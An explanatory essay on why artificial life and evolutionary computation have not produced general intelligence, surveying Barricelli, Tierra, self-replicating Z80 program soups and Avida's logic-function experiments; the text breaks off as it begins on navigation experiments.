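# Why artificial life and evolutionary computation have not evolved general intelligence, and what that shows

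## Artificial evolution and the question its record raises

Artificial evolution is evolution that runs inside a computer. Researchers set up a population of programs, strings or simulated creatures, let its members reproduce with small inherited changes, and watch which kinds become common. Two fields grew up around the idea. In evolutionary computation, engineers solve problems by repeatedly varying candidate solutions and keeping the better ones. Artificial life studies life-like processes by building them, mostly in software. Scientific American's *Life Evolves. Can Attempts to Create ‘Artificial Life’ Evolve, Too?* credits the computer scientist Christopher Langton with naming artificial life at a Los Alamos workshop in 1987, though the experiments go back to the early 1950s.

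Those experiments have produced parasites, working logic functions and swimming creatures that nobody designed, but nothing comparable to the evolution of microbes into animals that think. Taylor (2014), in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds*, reviewed six decades of attempts and found that nearly all of them had an initial burst of invention, after which nothing of a new kind appeared.

### Evolution as a procedure

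Things evolve if they reproduce, their offspring inherit small variations, and they compete for something limited, so that some leave more offspring than others. This doesn't require cells or DNA, and a person can carry it out on paper with a die.

A simple example of artificial evolution starts with four strings of six bits, each scored by its number of 1s. The two with the highest scores each leave one exact copy and one copy with a single bit flipped, at a position chosen by rolling a die. The other two are discarded.

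| Generation | Strings, with scores | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110100 (3), 001011 (3), 010010 (2), 000100 (1) | 2.25 |
| 1 | 110100 (3), 111100 (4), 001011 (3), 001010 (2) | 3 |
| 2 | 111100 (4), 111110 (5), 001011 (3), 011011 (4) | 4 |

The die came up 3 and 6 in the first round and 5 and 2 in the second, and in generation 1 a coin toss kept 001011 over 110100, which had the same score. One of the four mutations made its string worse, but the mean score still rose from 2.25 to 4 because selection removed the worse copy. Many systems also recombine parents, which can be much faster. For example, joining the first four bits of 111100 to the last two of 001011 gives 111111, a perfect score, in one step. After that the population cannot improve, however many more generations it runs, because 111111 is the best of the 64 possible strings of this length.

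The scoring rule in this example is a fitness function, a rule written by the designer that determines which candidates reproduce. *The Role of Evolution in Machine Intelligence* (Hannun, 2021) lists it among the key components of any evolutionary algorithm, along with the method of reproduction and the encoding. Encoding involves a distinction between a genotype, the inherited description of an organism, and a phenotype, the body and behaviour built from it. The two coincide in this example because the rule scores the bit string itself. If the six bits set the leg lengths and stride of a simulated walker, the string would be the genotype and the walker the phenotype. Mutation would still flip bits, but the fitness function would measure how far the walker got. How a description becomes a body matters a lot because, as Hannun points out, a genotype that lists every part individually scales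 badly to complicated bodies.

A rabbit's chances depend on foxes, other rabbits and how much grass the rabbits have left, all of which change as the rabbits do. Biotic selection arises from interactions like these among organisms, rather than from a fitness function (a scoring rule). Programmers usually try to produce it by having digital organisms (programs or simulated agents that reproduce with inherited variation) copy themselves in a world with limited room. Self-copying alone is not enough, because if only copying speed matters, the machine's fixed rules determine each program's fitness regardless of what the other programs do.

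Taylor's *Creativity in Evolution* (2001) describes an intermediate case, coevolution experiments in which evolving test cases produced better and faster algorithms than a fixed set of tests did. But the researcher had still specified the task, and the coevolving algorithms and tests had no way to produce a different one.

### Open-ended evolution and general intelligence

These systems seem to lack open-endedness. *Open-Ended Evolution*, a report by Taylor, Bedau and colleagues on a 2015 workshop in York, loosely defines an open-ended system as one that can keep producing novel organisms and does not settle into a state beyond which nothing fundamentally new occurs. Some researchers also require that the most complex organisms, or the ecosystem as a whole, grow more complex over time.

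Even an uninteresting process can easily satisfy the loose definition. Alastair Channon, one of the workshop's speakers, gave the example of bit strings that can vary in length, in a world that favours longer ones. Evolution there never stops, because every extra bit is a new adaptive trait.

General intelligence is the ability to learn and to solve problems across many unrelated domains, including problems that an organism's ancestors never met. The usual benchmark is human ability. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) take human-level AI to mean systems that match or exceed people in virtually every cognitive domain of interest. But general intelligence comes in degrees. The roboticist Hans Moravec describes an octopus that spent a long while probing a corked fishbowl with a lobster inside, then gripped the bowl with three tentacles and pulled the cork with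 another. If the inhabitants of a simulated world were getting better at solving such problems, that would be progress towards general intelligence, even if they were still far below human level.

Open-ended evolution does not imply such progress, even on the strict definition, and could continue forever without producing intelligence. Complexity can accumulate in armour, in metabolism, or in the contest between parasites and immune systems, as a great deal of it has on Earth. Stanley, Lehman and Soros, in an essay for O'Reilly, describe the human intellect as only one of evolution's many creations. Shulman and Bostrom note that intelligence also has disadvantages: it can require extra energy and delay maturity, and an animal with a short expected life has little time to benefit from learning.

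Intelligence does not require open-ended evolution, since engineers might produce it another way, such as through machine learning. But when nobody selects for intelligence directly, it can only arise as a by-product of evolution that keeps going, so a run that stalls at the level of parasites will not produce it.

### Von Neumann, Barricelli, and Conrad and Pattee

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to know how complicated machines could evolve from simpler ones. A machine that builds a copy of itself from a description must also give the copy that description. If the description had to contain a description of itself, that one would have to contain another, and so on without end. Von Neumann avoided this regress by having the machine use the description twice. The machine first follows it as instructions to build a new body, then copies it into that body without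 interpreting it. Some accidental changes in the description alter the offspring but leave it able to reproduce, so it passes them on. He worked this out for a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell changes state according to the states of its neighbours.

Von Neumann died in 1957 without running the design on a computer. In Taylor's reading, his system had the *potential* to grow more complex, but he said nothing about what would drive it to do so. He mentioned interactions between machines mainly as a nuisance that might disrupt copying.

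By then Nils Aall Barricelli, a viral geneticist with a background in physics, had already run evolution on a real computer at von Neumann's invitation. He came to the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton in 1953. Dyson writes in *Barricelli's Universe* that at 10:38 p.m. on March 3 of that year, Barricelli seeded a 5K memory with random numbers drawn from a shuffled deck of playing cards.

In *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* (1962), Barricelli explained why he needed more than mutation and selection. His simplest organisms are numbers in a row of squares. A positive number *m* reproduces *m* squares to the right in the next row, and a negative number reproduces to the left in the same way. When two numbers land in the same square, a mutation replaces them with their sum, minus whatever stood in that square before. For example, a 3 in the first square and a 1 in the third both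 land in the fourth, which then holds a 4 if it was empty before. The numbers reproduce and vary, and those best suited to the rules survive, but they never become anything more than numbers, however long the process runs.

Barricelli attributed this to a gap in Darwin's theory rather than a quirk of his model. He argued that a gene with only a few possible states can do no better than the fittest of them, so something must join simple replicators into larger wholes. He proposed symbiogenesis, the idea that genes were once independent, virus-like entities that came to live together. If *n* such entities join and each has two states, the result has 2ⁿ possible varieties, or about 10³⁰¹ for a thousand genes. He therefore changed the rules so that numbers needed one another to reproduce. His *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes*, published in Italian in 1954 and in English translation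 in 2026, describes the results as promising. According to the Institute, he saw new species, parasites and predators arise, and long periods of stasis that ended when a different kind of organism suddenly took over.

The count of 2ⁿ combinations proves less than Barricelli wanted. It shows that there are many possibilities, but not that selection can move through them by steps that are each advantageous. His runs did not settle the matter either, since attempts to get complex behaviour out of such systems had what Taylor calls limited success. Barricelli's number organisms still inspire research, including a project by Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues (2026) at a workshop in Copenhagen this year.

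Michael Conrad and Howard Pattee tried again in 1970, with a simulated ecosystem in which organisms could form mutually useful associations. The results disappointed them too. They wrote, in a passage that Taylor quotes, that variation and natural selection "are not necessarily sufficient to produce an evolution process", even inside an ecosystem. They thought their simulated world was too simple and proposed richer interactions and a more realistic environment. Barricelli had instead thought the theory lacked a principle, but neither he nor Conrad and Pattee concluded that complex life is improbable.

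### The argument from evolution, and a bias in the evidence

Outside artificial life, people have seen natural evolution as a reason for optimism about AI. Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, argued that if evolution has built something, designing an equally good one cannot be impossibly difficult. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before anyone had built an aeroplane, and brains similarly show that a physical system can think. He added that intelligence had evolved independently in several lineages, including those of octopuses and crows. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gave the argument two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence. The second is that if evolution could do this, we can probably do it too before long, by which he meant within centuries. The reasoning behind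 the second premise is that evolution works without the foresight that engineers have. Chalmers admitted that artificial evolution, like every other route to AI, had so far disappointed its pioneers, but he still thought the argument had some force.

We could not have observed evolution failing to produce us. Observers can only find themselves in places where observers exist, and the resulting bias in their evidence is called an observation selection effect. Whether intelligence comparable to ours evolves on nine in ten planets with life or on one in a trillion trillion, everyone who is around to ask will find that it evolved on their own planet. We therefore cannot tell which is true from the fact that evolution produced us alone, and Shulman and Bostrom object that the argument ignored this. Chalmers did allow that a critic might say evolution needed enormous luck. The selection effect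 explains why it would be so hard for us to detect that luck, if there was any.

### A hard route or a poor simulation

The computer experiments are interesting as evidence because nobody's existence depends on whether a simulated world produces a thinker, so people can record the failures as well as the successes. Researchers no doubt prefer to publish their more impressive runs, but that bias is mild by comparison, and it makes the record look better than it is. If simulated evolution keeps stalling, the route to intelligence may be hard, with few workable paths, and Earth may have been lucky. Or the simulations may never have been good enough to find a route that is quite easy.

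Finding nothing supports the first reading only to the extent that the search would have found something if it were there to find. The simulations may be inadequate in more than one way. Taylor thought that part of the problem was that the populations were too small and the runs too short, but that the design of the worlds was probably also at fault. A larger computer would allow larger populations and longer runs, but it would not fix the design of the worlds.

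Most of these projects did not aim to evolve intelligence. Barricelli wanted to test theories of evolution. Taylor's 2001 chapter puts Barricelli's models, those of Conrad and Pattee and several later ones in a group that gave up on evolving towards any high-level goal. According to Stanley, Lehman and Soros, builders of such worlds typically hope for an explosion of complexity, with creatures growing ever more intricate and inventive. A plateau is a failure by that standard, and the usual example is Tierra, a world of self-copying programs from the early 1990s. The aim in evolutionary computation is narrower. A run that evolves a good gait and then stops has succeeded, even though it has not produced a mind.

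Intelligence is absent from the record mostly because researchers were working on other things, which weakens its absence as evidence. It is still some evidence, though, because natural evolution produced intelligence without being directed toward it.

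## Self-replicating programs: Tierra and its successors

Tierra, described in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991), was an ecologist's attempt to recreate the Cambrian explosion, the burst of evolution roughly 540 million years ago in which dozens of major animal groups appeared. Ray was less interested in the origin of life, so he skipped it and wrote the first organism himself. He wanted organisms to copy themselves because a simulator that copies them needs a rule, fixed in advance, for choosing which ones to copy, and he thought selection by such a rule could never be as creative as natural selection. Without the rule, he expected organisms to exploit one another in ways no programmer would think of.

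### The simulated computer and its first organism

Tierra is a simulated computer whose memory, which Ray called the soup, holds 60,000 instructions. Each organism is a program that occupies a block of this memory. Ray avoided real machine code partly because an evolving program might escape as a virus, and partly because almost any random change to a working machine-code program breaks it.

Ray made two changes to reduce the brittleness. The first was a language of only 32 instructions. Real instruction sets can look just as small, but many of their instructions contain numbers, and for mutation each different number makes a different instruction. By his count, some versions of the language of Core Wars, a game in which programs fight over memory, have about 10¹¹ instructions in this sense. Tierran instructions contain no numbers, so a program that needs a 4 starts from 0, flips the lowest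 bit to get 1, and doubles it twice. Each instruction takes five bits, and since 2⁵ is 32, a flipped bit always gives another valid instruction.

The second change was to how programs jump from one piece of code to another. In ordinary machine code, a jump contains the exact address where execution should continue, so inserting a single instruction can break it. A Tierran jump instead contains a pattern written with two instructions that do nothing, 0 and 1. The system searches outwards in both directions for the nearest complementary pattern, and execution continues just after it. For example, a jump followed by 0001 leads to the nearest 1110. Ray took the idea from proteins, which bind to any matching surface they drift into.

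This search can cross from one organism into another. An organism can write only to its own block and a second block reserved for its offspring, but it can read and run any code within range, usually 200 to 400 instructions.

Every organism has its own simulated processor, and the system runs each processor in turn for a short slice of time. Equal slices favour short programs, which need fewer steps to copy themselves. Ray could remove that advantage by making the slices proportional to length. When the memory is 80% full, a routine called the reaper starts deleting organisms from the top of a queue. New organisms join at the bottom, and an organism moves up whenever one of its instructions fails, so the reaper tends to delete old and faulty programs first.

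Mutation has three sources. A bit somewhere in the soup flips about once every 10,000 instructions executed. Copying also flips one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied. Finally, instructions occasionally execute incorrectly, so an instruction to add one may add two or nothing.

Ray wrote the 80-instruction ancestor to debug the simulator, and it only copies itself. It locates the pattern 1111 that marks its beginning and the pattern 1110 that marks its end, then subtracts one address from the other to get its length. It reserves a block of that length and calls its copying routine, marked 1100, which copies the 80 instructions one at a time. A last instruction gives the offspring its own processor, and the parent begins the next copy. The first copy takes 839 steps. After about 400,000 steps, some 375 organisms have filled the soup, and the reaper starts killing them.

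### Parasites and their successors

A single flipped bit can turn the ancestor's offspring into parasites by changing the marker of the copying routine from 1100 to 1110, which is the marker for the organism's end. The mutant then calculates its length as 45 instead of 80 and copies only its first 45 instructions into its offspring. This offspring has no copying routine, so it cannot reproduce alone. But when it calls the routine, the search for 1100 continues into neighbouring programs. If an ancestor is within range, the parasite's processor runs the ancestor's copying routine. The processor still holds the parasite's location and length, so the routine copies the parasite.

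The host loses nothing directly, but the parasite is shorter and outcompetes it when both get equal slices of processor time. Once hosts become scarce, most parasites have no copying routine within range. Their calls fail, the reaper deletes them, and the hosts recover. The two populations rise and fall in cycles, like those of predators and prey. Parasites usually appear within the first few million steps of a run.

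Some organisms of length 79 then proved resistant to parasites. When Ray placed a parasite between two of them, it reproduced a little and soon vanished, whereas parasites and ancestors could coexist indefinitely. Parasites of length 51 occasionally overcame the resistance, but only one of the 15 variants Ray tested against a resistant host succeeded.

Other organisms, which Ray called hyperparasites, evolved to exploit the parasites. One that he analysed differed from the ancestor in 19 of its 80 instructions. The ancestor's copying routine returns control to whichever program called it, but the hyperparasite's routine jumps to its own reproductive code, which measures the hyperparasite again and stores its location and length in the processor. Once a parasite's processor enters this routine, it produces hyperparasites from then on. This drove the parasites extinct and left communities of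 close relatives.

In those communities, organisms 61 instructions long evolved that could reproduce only in groups. Each had a jump that should have led back to its own beginning but used a marker found at its end. The jump worked only if a similar organism lay just before it in memory, because execution then ran off the end of that neighbour and into the organism's own beginning. Ray thought these organisms benefited from being short, since they were 24% shorter than the ancestor and their markers had shrunk from four instructions to three. Cheaters 27 instructions long then spread by sitting between neighbours and capturing execution as it passed from one to the next.

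Ray had programmed none of these relationships. He told Messenger, the University of Delaware's magazine, that he had no idea Tierra would produce so many types. The relationships are a clear case of biotic selection (selection through interactions among the organisms), and they affected the whole community. In one experiment, Ray switched off mutation and started with hosts of 20 different lengths. After 30 million steps, only the eight shortest were left. When he added one kind of parasite to the same community, 16 kinds survived, counting the parasite.

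Still, all the organisms in this sequence do nothing except reproduce. They differ in whose copying routine runs and what it copies.

### Where the runs stopped

*Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*, Ray's longer account of the same work, includes runs in which he measured progress by efficiency. With selection for short programs, the best run went from 80 instructions and 839 steps per copy to 22 instructions and 146 steps, which made copying 5.75 times as fast. Ray repeated the experiment, changing only the random numbers. Every run reached a minimum length, 22 instructions in one and 27 or 30 in others, and got no shorter however long it continued. A run stuck at 30 had not reached the shortest possible program, since a 22-instruction one exists, but evolution could not easily get there from the 30-instruction program.

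The most ingenious organism evolved in a run of 15 billion steps. The ancestor copies one instruction, checks whether it has finished, and jumps back to copy the next. The evolved program copied three instructions before each check, so it spent less time checking and jumping. Human programmers also use this technique, which they call unrolling the loop. It reduced the number of steps needed to copy an instruction from ten to six, in a program only 36 instructions long. Ray regarded this as an example of evolution increasing complexity.

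When each program's time slice was proportional to its length, long periods of little change alternated with sudden shifts. Programs stayed at around 80 instructions for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps. Then, within one or two million steps, communities of programs with 400 to 800 instructions replaced them. Ray never saw much longer or shorter programs replace these communities, though two of the communities died out, probably because the mutation rate was too high for genomes that long.

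Ray expected each adaptation to create openings for others, because every new organism becomes part of the environment of the rest, and he thought complexity would lead to more complexity. But Taylor reports that every run eventually reached a state in which the only new variants were selectively neutral, doing no better than the ones they replaced. Taylor thinks this is partly because the language allowed so few kinds of interaction.

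### Measuring the complexity of Tierran organisms

Length alone doesn't show that a program of 400 or 800 instructions is an advance on one of 80, because the extra instructions may have no effect. In *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Standish (2002) therefore measured how much of each genotype mattered.

His definition of complexity is the information left over after allowing for all the genotypes that would have done just as well:

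C(x) = lim (s → ∞) [ s log₂ N − log₂ ω(s, x) ]

*N* is the number of possible instructions, which is 32 in Tierra. The first term is the information needed to pick out one string of *s* instructions. In the second term, ω is the number of strings up to that length that are equivalent to the organism *x*. If an organism has 80 instructions, but any instruction would do at 20 of the positions, then 32²⁰ genotypes are equivalent to it, and its complexity is the 300 bits needed to specify the other 60 instructions. A long random string scores zero, because every other string of gibberish is equivalent to it. The standard measure in computer science, the length of the shortest program that produces a string, has the disadvantage of being highest for random strings.

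The definition depends on what "equivalent" means. Tierran organisms affect one another, so Standish treated two of them as equivalent if they behaved identically when paired with each of the others. He took organisms from a long run, tested every pairing in a faster, purpose-built simulator, and sorted the organisms into 26 types, which he called archetypes. He could not count each archetype's equivalents exactly, because there can be 32²⁰ or more, so he followed chains of mutations that left behaviour unchanged, usually for two steps, and took random samples where such mutations were common. The calculation used nearly eight years of processor time. A much cruder method, counting the positions that cannot change without changing the behaviour, took about three hours and gave similar results, though the full estimate was up to 58% higher.

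The run lasted 6 billion instructions, with time slices proportional to length. The longest organisms grew from 80 instructions to 526 within the first 1.4 billion, but complexity showed no sign of rising. These are eight of the 26 archetypes:

| Length | First appeared (millions of instructions) | Complexity (equivalent number of instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| 80 (the ancestor) | 0 | 70.0 |
| 45 | 2 | 36.8 |
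| 155 | 66 | 5.0 |
| 157 | 66 | 62.9 |
| 236 | 359 | 63.8 |
| 198 | 2,434 | 39.4 |
| 397 | 3,321 | 34.3 |
| 38 | 5,104 | 26.2 |

The ancestor has the highest score of all 26 archetypes. The nine that appeared after the first half-billion instructions had run all score below 44. The longest of these has 397 instructions, but most of the added length was padding.

Standish cautioned that this was not an especially long run for Tierra, and that real complexity might take much longer to build up in the parts of the genome that have no function. It was also only one run. Ray's unrolled loop appeared in a run two and a half times as long, but it would not have changed the result. Complexity on this definition can never exceed length, so that organism, with 36 instructions, would score at most 36, about half the score of the ancestor Ray wrote by hand. Ray offered it as an example of growing complexity,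 but he was judging how clever the algorithm was, whereas Standish was measuring how much of it evolution had to specify. On Standish's measure, a shorter program does not score higher for doing the same job better. Still, his measure, which fell during the run, seems more relevant to whether evolution was accumulating anything.

### Network Tierra

Ray next wanted to give the organisms a larger and more varied world. In *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms*, Ray (1995) planned to connect thousands of computers into a single habitat, using spare processor time donated by their owners. Ray hoped this would set off a digital Cambrian explosion.

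In this version, Network Tierra, programs could move from one computer to another. Conditions differed between machines and changed through the day. If somebody touched the keyboard or mouse, Tierra stopped running on that machine for ten minutes. An organism that could detect busy machines and move to idle ones would have an advantage, so selection could now favor an ability other than copying.

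Ray also started from a more elaborate organism. *Evolution of Complexity*, one of the project's web pages, explains that most of the complex forms on Earth came after single cells evolved into many-celled bodies, which were complex because their cells did different jobs. The software equivalent of a cell was a thread, one of several processes that run the same program at once. Earlier versions of Tierra had readily evolved extra threads, but these all did the same work. Ray and Hart (1999), in *Evolution of differentiated multi-threaded digital organisms*, describe a seed organism that grows to ten cells, two for reproduction and eight for sensing.

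At first this organism lost much of its structure as it evolved. *Non-functional Sensory System*, another of the project's pages, describes a typical descendant that had more cells than the seed but only one type of cell. It had lost the genes for sensing and for dividing up the work, and used only 125 of the 4,352 bytes in its genome, or 2.9%. The cause was at least partly bugs in the code for the sensory system, which the programmer Joseph Hart found, according to *Computer 'Life Form' Mutates in Evolution Experiment*, a New York Times report. Organisms whose senses don't work gain nothing from eight sensory cells, so it isn't surprising that they lost them.

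The results improved once the sensors worked. Ray (1998) reports several gene duplications after which the reproductive cells used one copy, the sensory cells used the other, and the copies gradually diverged. Biologists think complex genomes evolved largely in this way. The organisms also evolved various rules for deciding which machine to move to. According to the newspaper report, more complex organisms appeared as soon as the repaired version started, but it was too early to say whether the huge increase in complexity that Ray wanted would follow.

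In 2002, Standish described Network Tierra's success as mixed. Its organisms could now keep the multicellularity their designers had built in, despite mutation, whereas earlier ones had reverted to a single cell type. But the team had not achieved growth in complexity.

### Replicators that nobody wrote

All these runs started with a program that could already copy itself, but such programs can also arise without a programmer writing them. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) credits the computer scientist John Koza with an early demonstration. He noticed that random search through programs written in Lisp could find some that copied themselves.

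In *Computational Life* (2024), Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues filled a soup with random programs that could not copy themselves, and let them run and alter one another. No fitness function decided which programs reproduced. Self-replicators still tended to arise in several simple programming languages and machine instruction sets. They arose even without background mutation, because the programs created enough variation by rewriting themselves and each other. The researchers also report that the dynamics became increasingly complex after the first replicators appeared.

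In July 2026 largely the same group at Google published a follow-up, *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026), in which they gave the programs a task besides replicating. They used 524,288 programs of 32 random bytes each, in the machine code of the Z80, an old microprocessor. They divided the programs among 32 niches and gave each niche a polynomial to calculate, such as n² + n. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so a program has to multiply by repeated addition.

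In every round each program has a 1 in 64 chance of a random change to one byte. The system then pairs programs up and tests the first of each pair on its polynomial, with three different inputs between 0 and 15. A program that gives three right answers gets to interact with its partner with a probability of

p = 1 − 0.3 × k / 512

where *k* is the average number of instructions it used, up to a limit of 512. One that stops after 64 instructions has a probability of 0.96, and one that uses all 512 has 0.7. If it fails the test, its probability is only 0.3. When two programs interact, the system joins them into a single block of 64 bytes, runs it from the first byte, and splits the result in half again. One program replaces the other only if the code happens to copy itself across. Avida, an earlier system inspired by Tierra, also rewards computation, but with extra processor time that speeds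 up a built-in copying instruction. Here a correct answer brings only a chance to interact, which is useless to a program that cannot copy itself.

Over a million rounds, replication and problem-solving evolved together. The first successful replicators were long chains of instructions that each moved two bytes into the partner's half of the memory. These chains took up all 32 bytes and left no room for calculation, so the number of polynomials solved fell as they spread. They were later replaced by a better design that used the Z80 instruction LDIR, which copies an entire block of memory by itself. A replicator of this kind needs only four bytes, which leaves 28 for arithmetic. The number of polynomials solved started to grow only after this design appeared.

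The short replicators also survived mutation better, and they took over even when Cicala and colleagues removed the calculation tasks, although this took longer. The tasks had more influence on how programs reproduced when the researchers disabled LDIR and its closest relatives. Programs then evolved a loop that copied one byte at a time. This design consistently took over when there were tasks, but without them it had not fully taken over after ten million rounds.

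These results show that evolution in a computer does not need a hand-written ancestor, but not that replicators arise easily in every language. LDIR does in one instruction what Ray's ancestor needed a whole routine for. The four-byte replicator is 32 bits long, whereas Ray's original had 400 bits and the shortest one that evolved in Tierra has 110 (22 instructions of five bits each).

### Easier problems as stepping stones

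Cicala and colleagues also varied how often programs could interact across niches. In the original setup, a program's partner was usually a neighbour from the same niche, but in 5% of interactions it could come from anywhere. With no exchange between niches, the programs solved nothing beyond linear functions such as 2n. At a rate of 50%, they did worse on the harder polynomials than at 5%. The researchers then gave the entire population one polynomial at a time, so that each task had 32 times as many programs. In these runs, the programs solved at most 15 of the simplest polynomials, and partial credit for nearly correct answers didn't help.

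A little exchange between niches helped because solutions to easy polynomials could evolve into more complex ones. Programs that solved a hard polynomial tended to have ancestors from particular easier niches. The ancestry records identify only the last solved niche that a lineage received material from, and the useful code may have evolved elsewhere. The researchers therefore tested the route directly by training whole populations on a sequence of tasks taken from these records, starting with 2n, n² + n and 2n² + n before any cubic. This sequence worked markedly better on quadratics and cubics than one a person might have chosen, which started with n, n² and n³.

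Self-replication did not make the programs better at solving problems. In a control experiment, the researchers switched it off and had the system copy programs perfectly, as an ordinary evolutionary algorithm would. That version solved more of the hard polynomials, because programs had all 32 bytes for calculation and never corrupted their offspring. Programs that had to copy themselves found a wider range of routes to each solution, even when the researchers varied the mutation rate, but this variety did not lead to more solutions.

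Because long calculations were penalised, the programs also evolved to halt as soon as they had an answer. By an accident of the design, the part of the processor that holds the polynomial's input always contains zero when programs interact. In a minority of runs, some programs evolved to halt only if it contained something else, so they stopped early in the test but kept running when there was a partner to copy themselves into. This is a simple case of behaviour that depends on circumstances, and the experiment was not designed to produce it.

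Cicala and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks were simple and all of one type, that 32 bytes limits how complex a solution can be, and that programs had no way to cooperate on a problem. In larger experiments with 64 niches, some programs could calculate sixth-degree polynomials. But the researchers chose the polynomials, and a program had little to gain from any ability beyond calculating them, copying more reliably or finishing sooner.

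## Avida: evolving programs that are rewarded for computing

A program in Tierra could gain only by copying itself more efficiently or by exploiting its neighbours. Avida's programs copy themselves too, but they also get extra processor time if they complete tasks that the experimenter has listed, such as adding two numbers. Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida in 1993 at the California Institute of Technology, and according to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* it has become the most widely used system for studying digital evolution.

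### How rewards speed up copying

Every organism in Avida has its own memory and simulated processor. The processor has three registers, each holding one 32-bit number, and two stacks that can hold more. In the usual set-up, organisms cannot run code in a neighbour's memory, so parasites like those in Tierra cannot arise. Organisms live on a grid, one to a cell, and compete for space. When one reproduces, its offspring goes into the parent's cell or one of the eight cells around it, replacing any organism already there.

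An organism's speed depends on the length of its genome and on its merit, which is the product of all the rewards it has earned. Its expected rate of reproduction is

fitness = merit × length / steps per copy

where the last term is the number of instructions it executes to produce one offspring. Length is in the formula so that long programs do not lose out merely because they take longer to copy. In the best-known experiment, the ancestor has 50 instructions, needs 189 steps per copy and earns no rewards. Its merit is therefore 1 and its fitness is 50/189, or about 0.26. A reward of 2 doubles that. To gain as much without a reward, it would have to copy itself in half as many steps.

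*Evolution of genetic organization in digital organisms*, an early paper that used Avida, describes the population as adapting both to the need to reproduce and to a fitness landscape that the researcher imposes. Avida therefore falls between Tierra and an ordinary evolutionary algorithm. The researcher decides which abilities to reward but doesn't rank the programs and copy the best ones.

### Nine logic functions

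*The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) reports the best-known Avida experiment, which rewarded organisms for computing any of nine logic functions. An organism reads one or two 32-bit strings and must output the result of applying the function at every position, and it earns nothing if even one bit is wrong. The nine are all the logic functions of one or two inputs except ECHO, which outputs its input unchanged.

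The only logic instruction in Avida's language is NAND, which gives 0 if both input bits are 1 and gives 1 otherwise. Organisms have to build all other logic functions from it. If a function needs at least *n* NANDs, its reward is 2ⁿ.

| Function | Output is 1 when | NANDs needed | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | A is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | A and B are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | both are 1 | 2 | 4 |
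| OR_N | A is 1 or B is 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | at least one is 1 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N | A is 1 and B is 0 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | both are 0 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | A and B differ | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | A and B agree | 5 | 32 |

This set became a standard environment for Avida experiments, usually known as "logic-9", as *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017) notes.

EQU (short for "equals") is the hardest of the nine. It can be built from five NANDs like this:

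- W = A NAND B
- X = A NAND W
- Y = B NAND W
- Z = X NAND Y
- EQU = Z NAND Z

| A | B | W | X | Y | Z | EQU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Every intermediate column is a function on the reward list. W is NAND, X and Y are OR_N with the inputs in either order, and Z is XOR. A lineage that followed this route could earn a reward at each stage.

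The program is harder to write than it looks from the table, because it has to read in two numbers, keep the intermediate results in the right registers and output the final result. The shortest program for EQU that the researchers could write has 19 instructions, and it doesn't copy itself.

### The EQU experiment

Each population started as 3,600 copies of the ancestor, enough to fill the grid. Fifteen of the ancestor's 50 instructions copy the program. The other 35 do nothing, and serve as raw material for mutation. Each new copy has an average of 0.225 new mutations. No single mutation can give the ancestor even the simplest of the nine functions. Each run lasted long enough for 15,873 generations at the ancestor's rate of reproduction.

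EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when all nine functions earned rewards, but in none of 50 when only EQU did. The populations rewarded only for EQU failed despite testing more genotypes, an average of 21.5 million each compared with 12.2 million in the other group. They tested more because their organisms had smaller genomes and reproduced faster.

No particular simpler function had to be rewarded for EQU to evolve. Lenski and colleagues tried all 36 ways of removing the reward for one or two of the eight simpler functions, with ten populations for each. EQU evolved at least once in every case and in 124 of the 360 populations overall (34%). It evolved in 46% of populations when every function was rewarded, but the difference could be due to chance. The experiment does not show how few of the simpler functions could be rewarded for EQU still to evolve, because they went straight from removing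 two rewards to removing all eight.

Avida keeps complete records, so the researchers could follow one lineage from the ancestor to EQU through 111 steps, each with one or more mutations. Of these steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it. Most of the harmful steps did little damage, but step 110 destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and cut its fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had the resulting genotype, and the next mutation in the lineage produced EQU.

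The harmful mutation might have come right before such a valuable one by chance. To check, the researchers reversed it in the first organism that could perform EQU, and the organism lost that ability, which showed that EQU depended on the harmful mutation. Five of the 23 successful populations had a harmful mutation immediately before EQU appeared, and in three of those five, EQU depended on it.

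The genome of the first EQU organism in this lineage had 60 instructions. Of these, 35 were essential for EQU, and 22 of those 35 also served simpler functions. So a single mutation completed EQU by connecting code that selection had already preserved for other reasons. In 20 of the 23 populations, the mutation that completed EQU also destroyed at least one simpler function, and in 20 it would have been harmful overall if EQU had not been rewarded.

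Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to complain that they had stacked the deck by choosing a complex function whose simpler relatives were also useful, and advocates of intelligent design have pressed this complaint. They replied that this is precisely what evolutionary theory requires. That is a good answer to whether mutation and selection can build something complex, but it is less helpful for judging whether a simulated world would lead to intelligence without help, because the experimenters chose which simpler functions to reward and set each reward according to the function's difficulty.

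The list of rewards also caps merit. An organism that performs all nine functions has a merit of 2²⁵, or about 33.5 million, and cannot raise it further because repeating a function earns nothing. The lineage that the researchers traced was performing all nine by step 306 of the 344 recorded. After that, it could improve only by copying itself more efficiently. A mutant that could multiply, sort a list or combine three inputs would have gained nothing from it.

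### Following paths and counting steps

Computing logic functions is very different from behaviour, because an organism receives numbers and returns an answer without having to act on anything. In *The Evolutionary Origins of Memory Use in Navigation*, Grabowski (2009) gave Avida's organisms an environment to move through and tested whether they would evolve to use memory.

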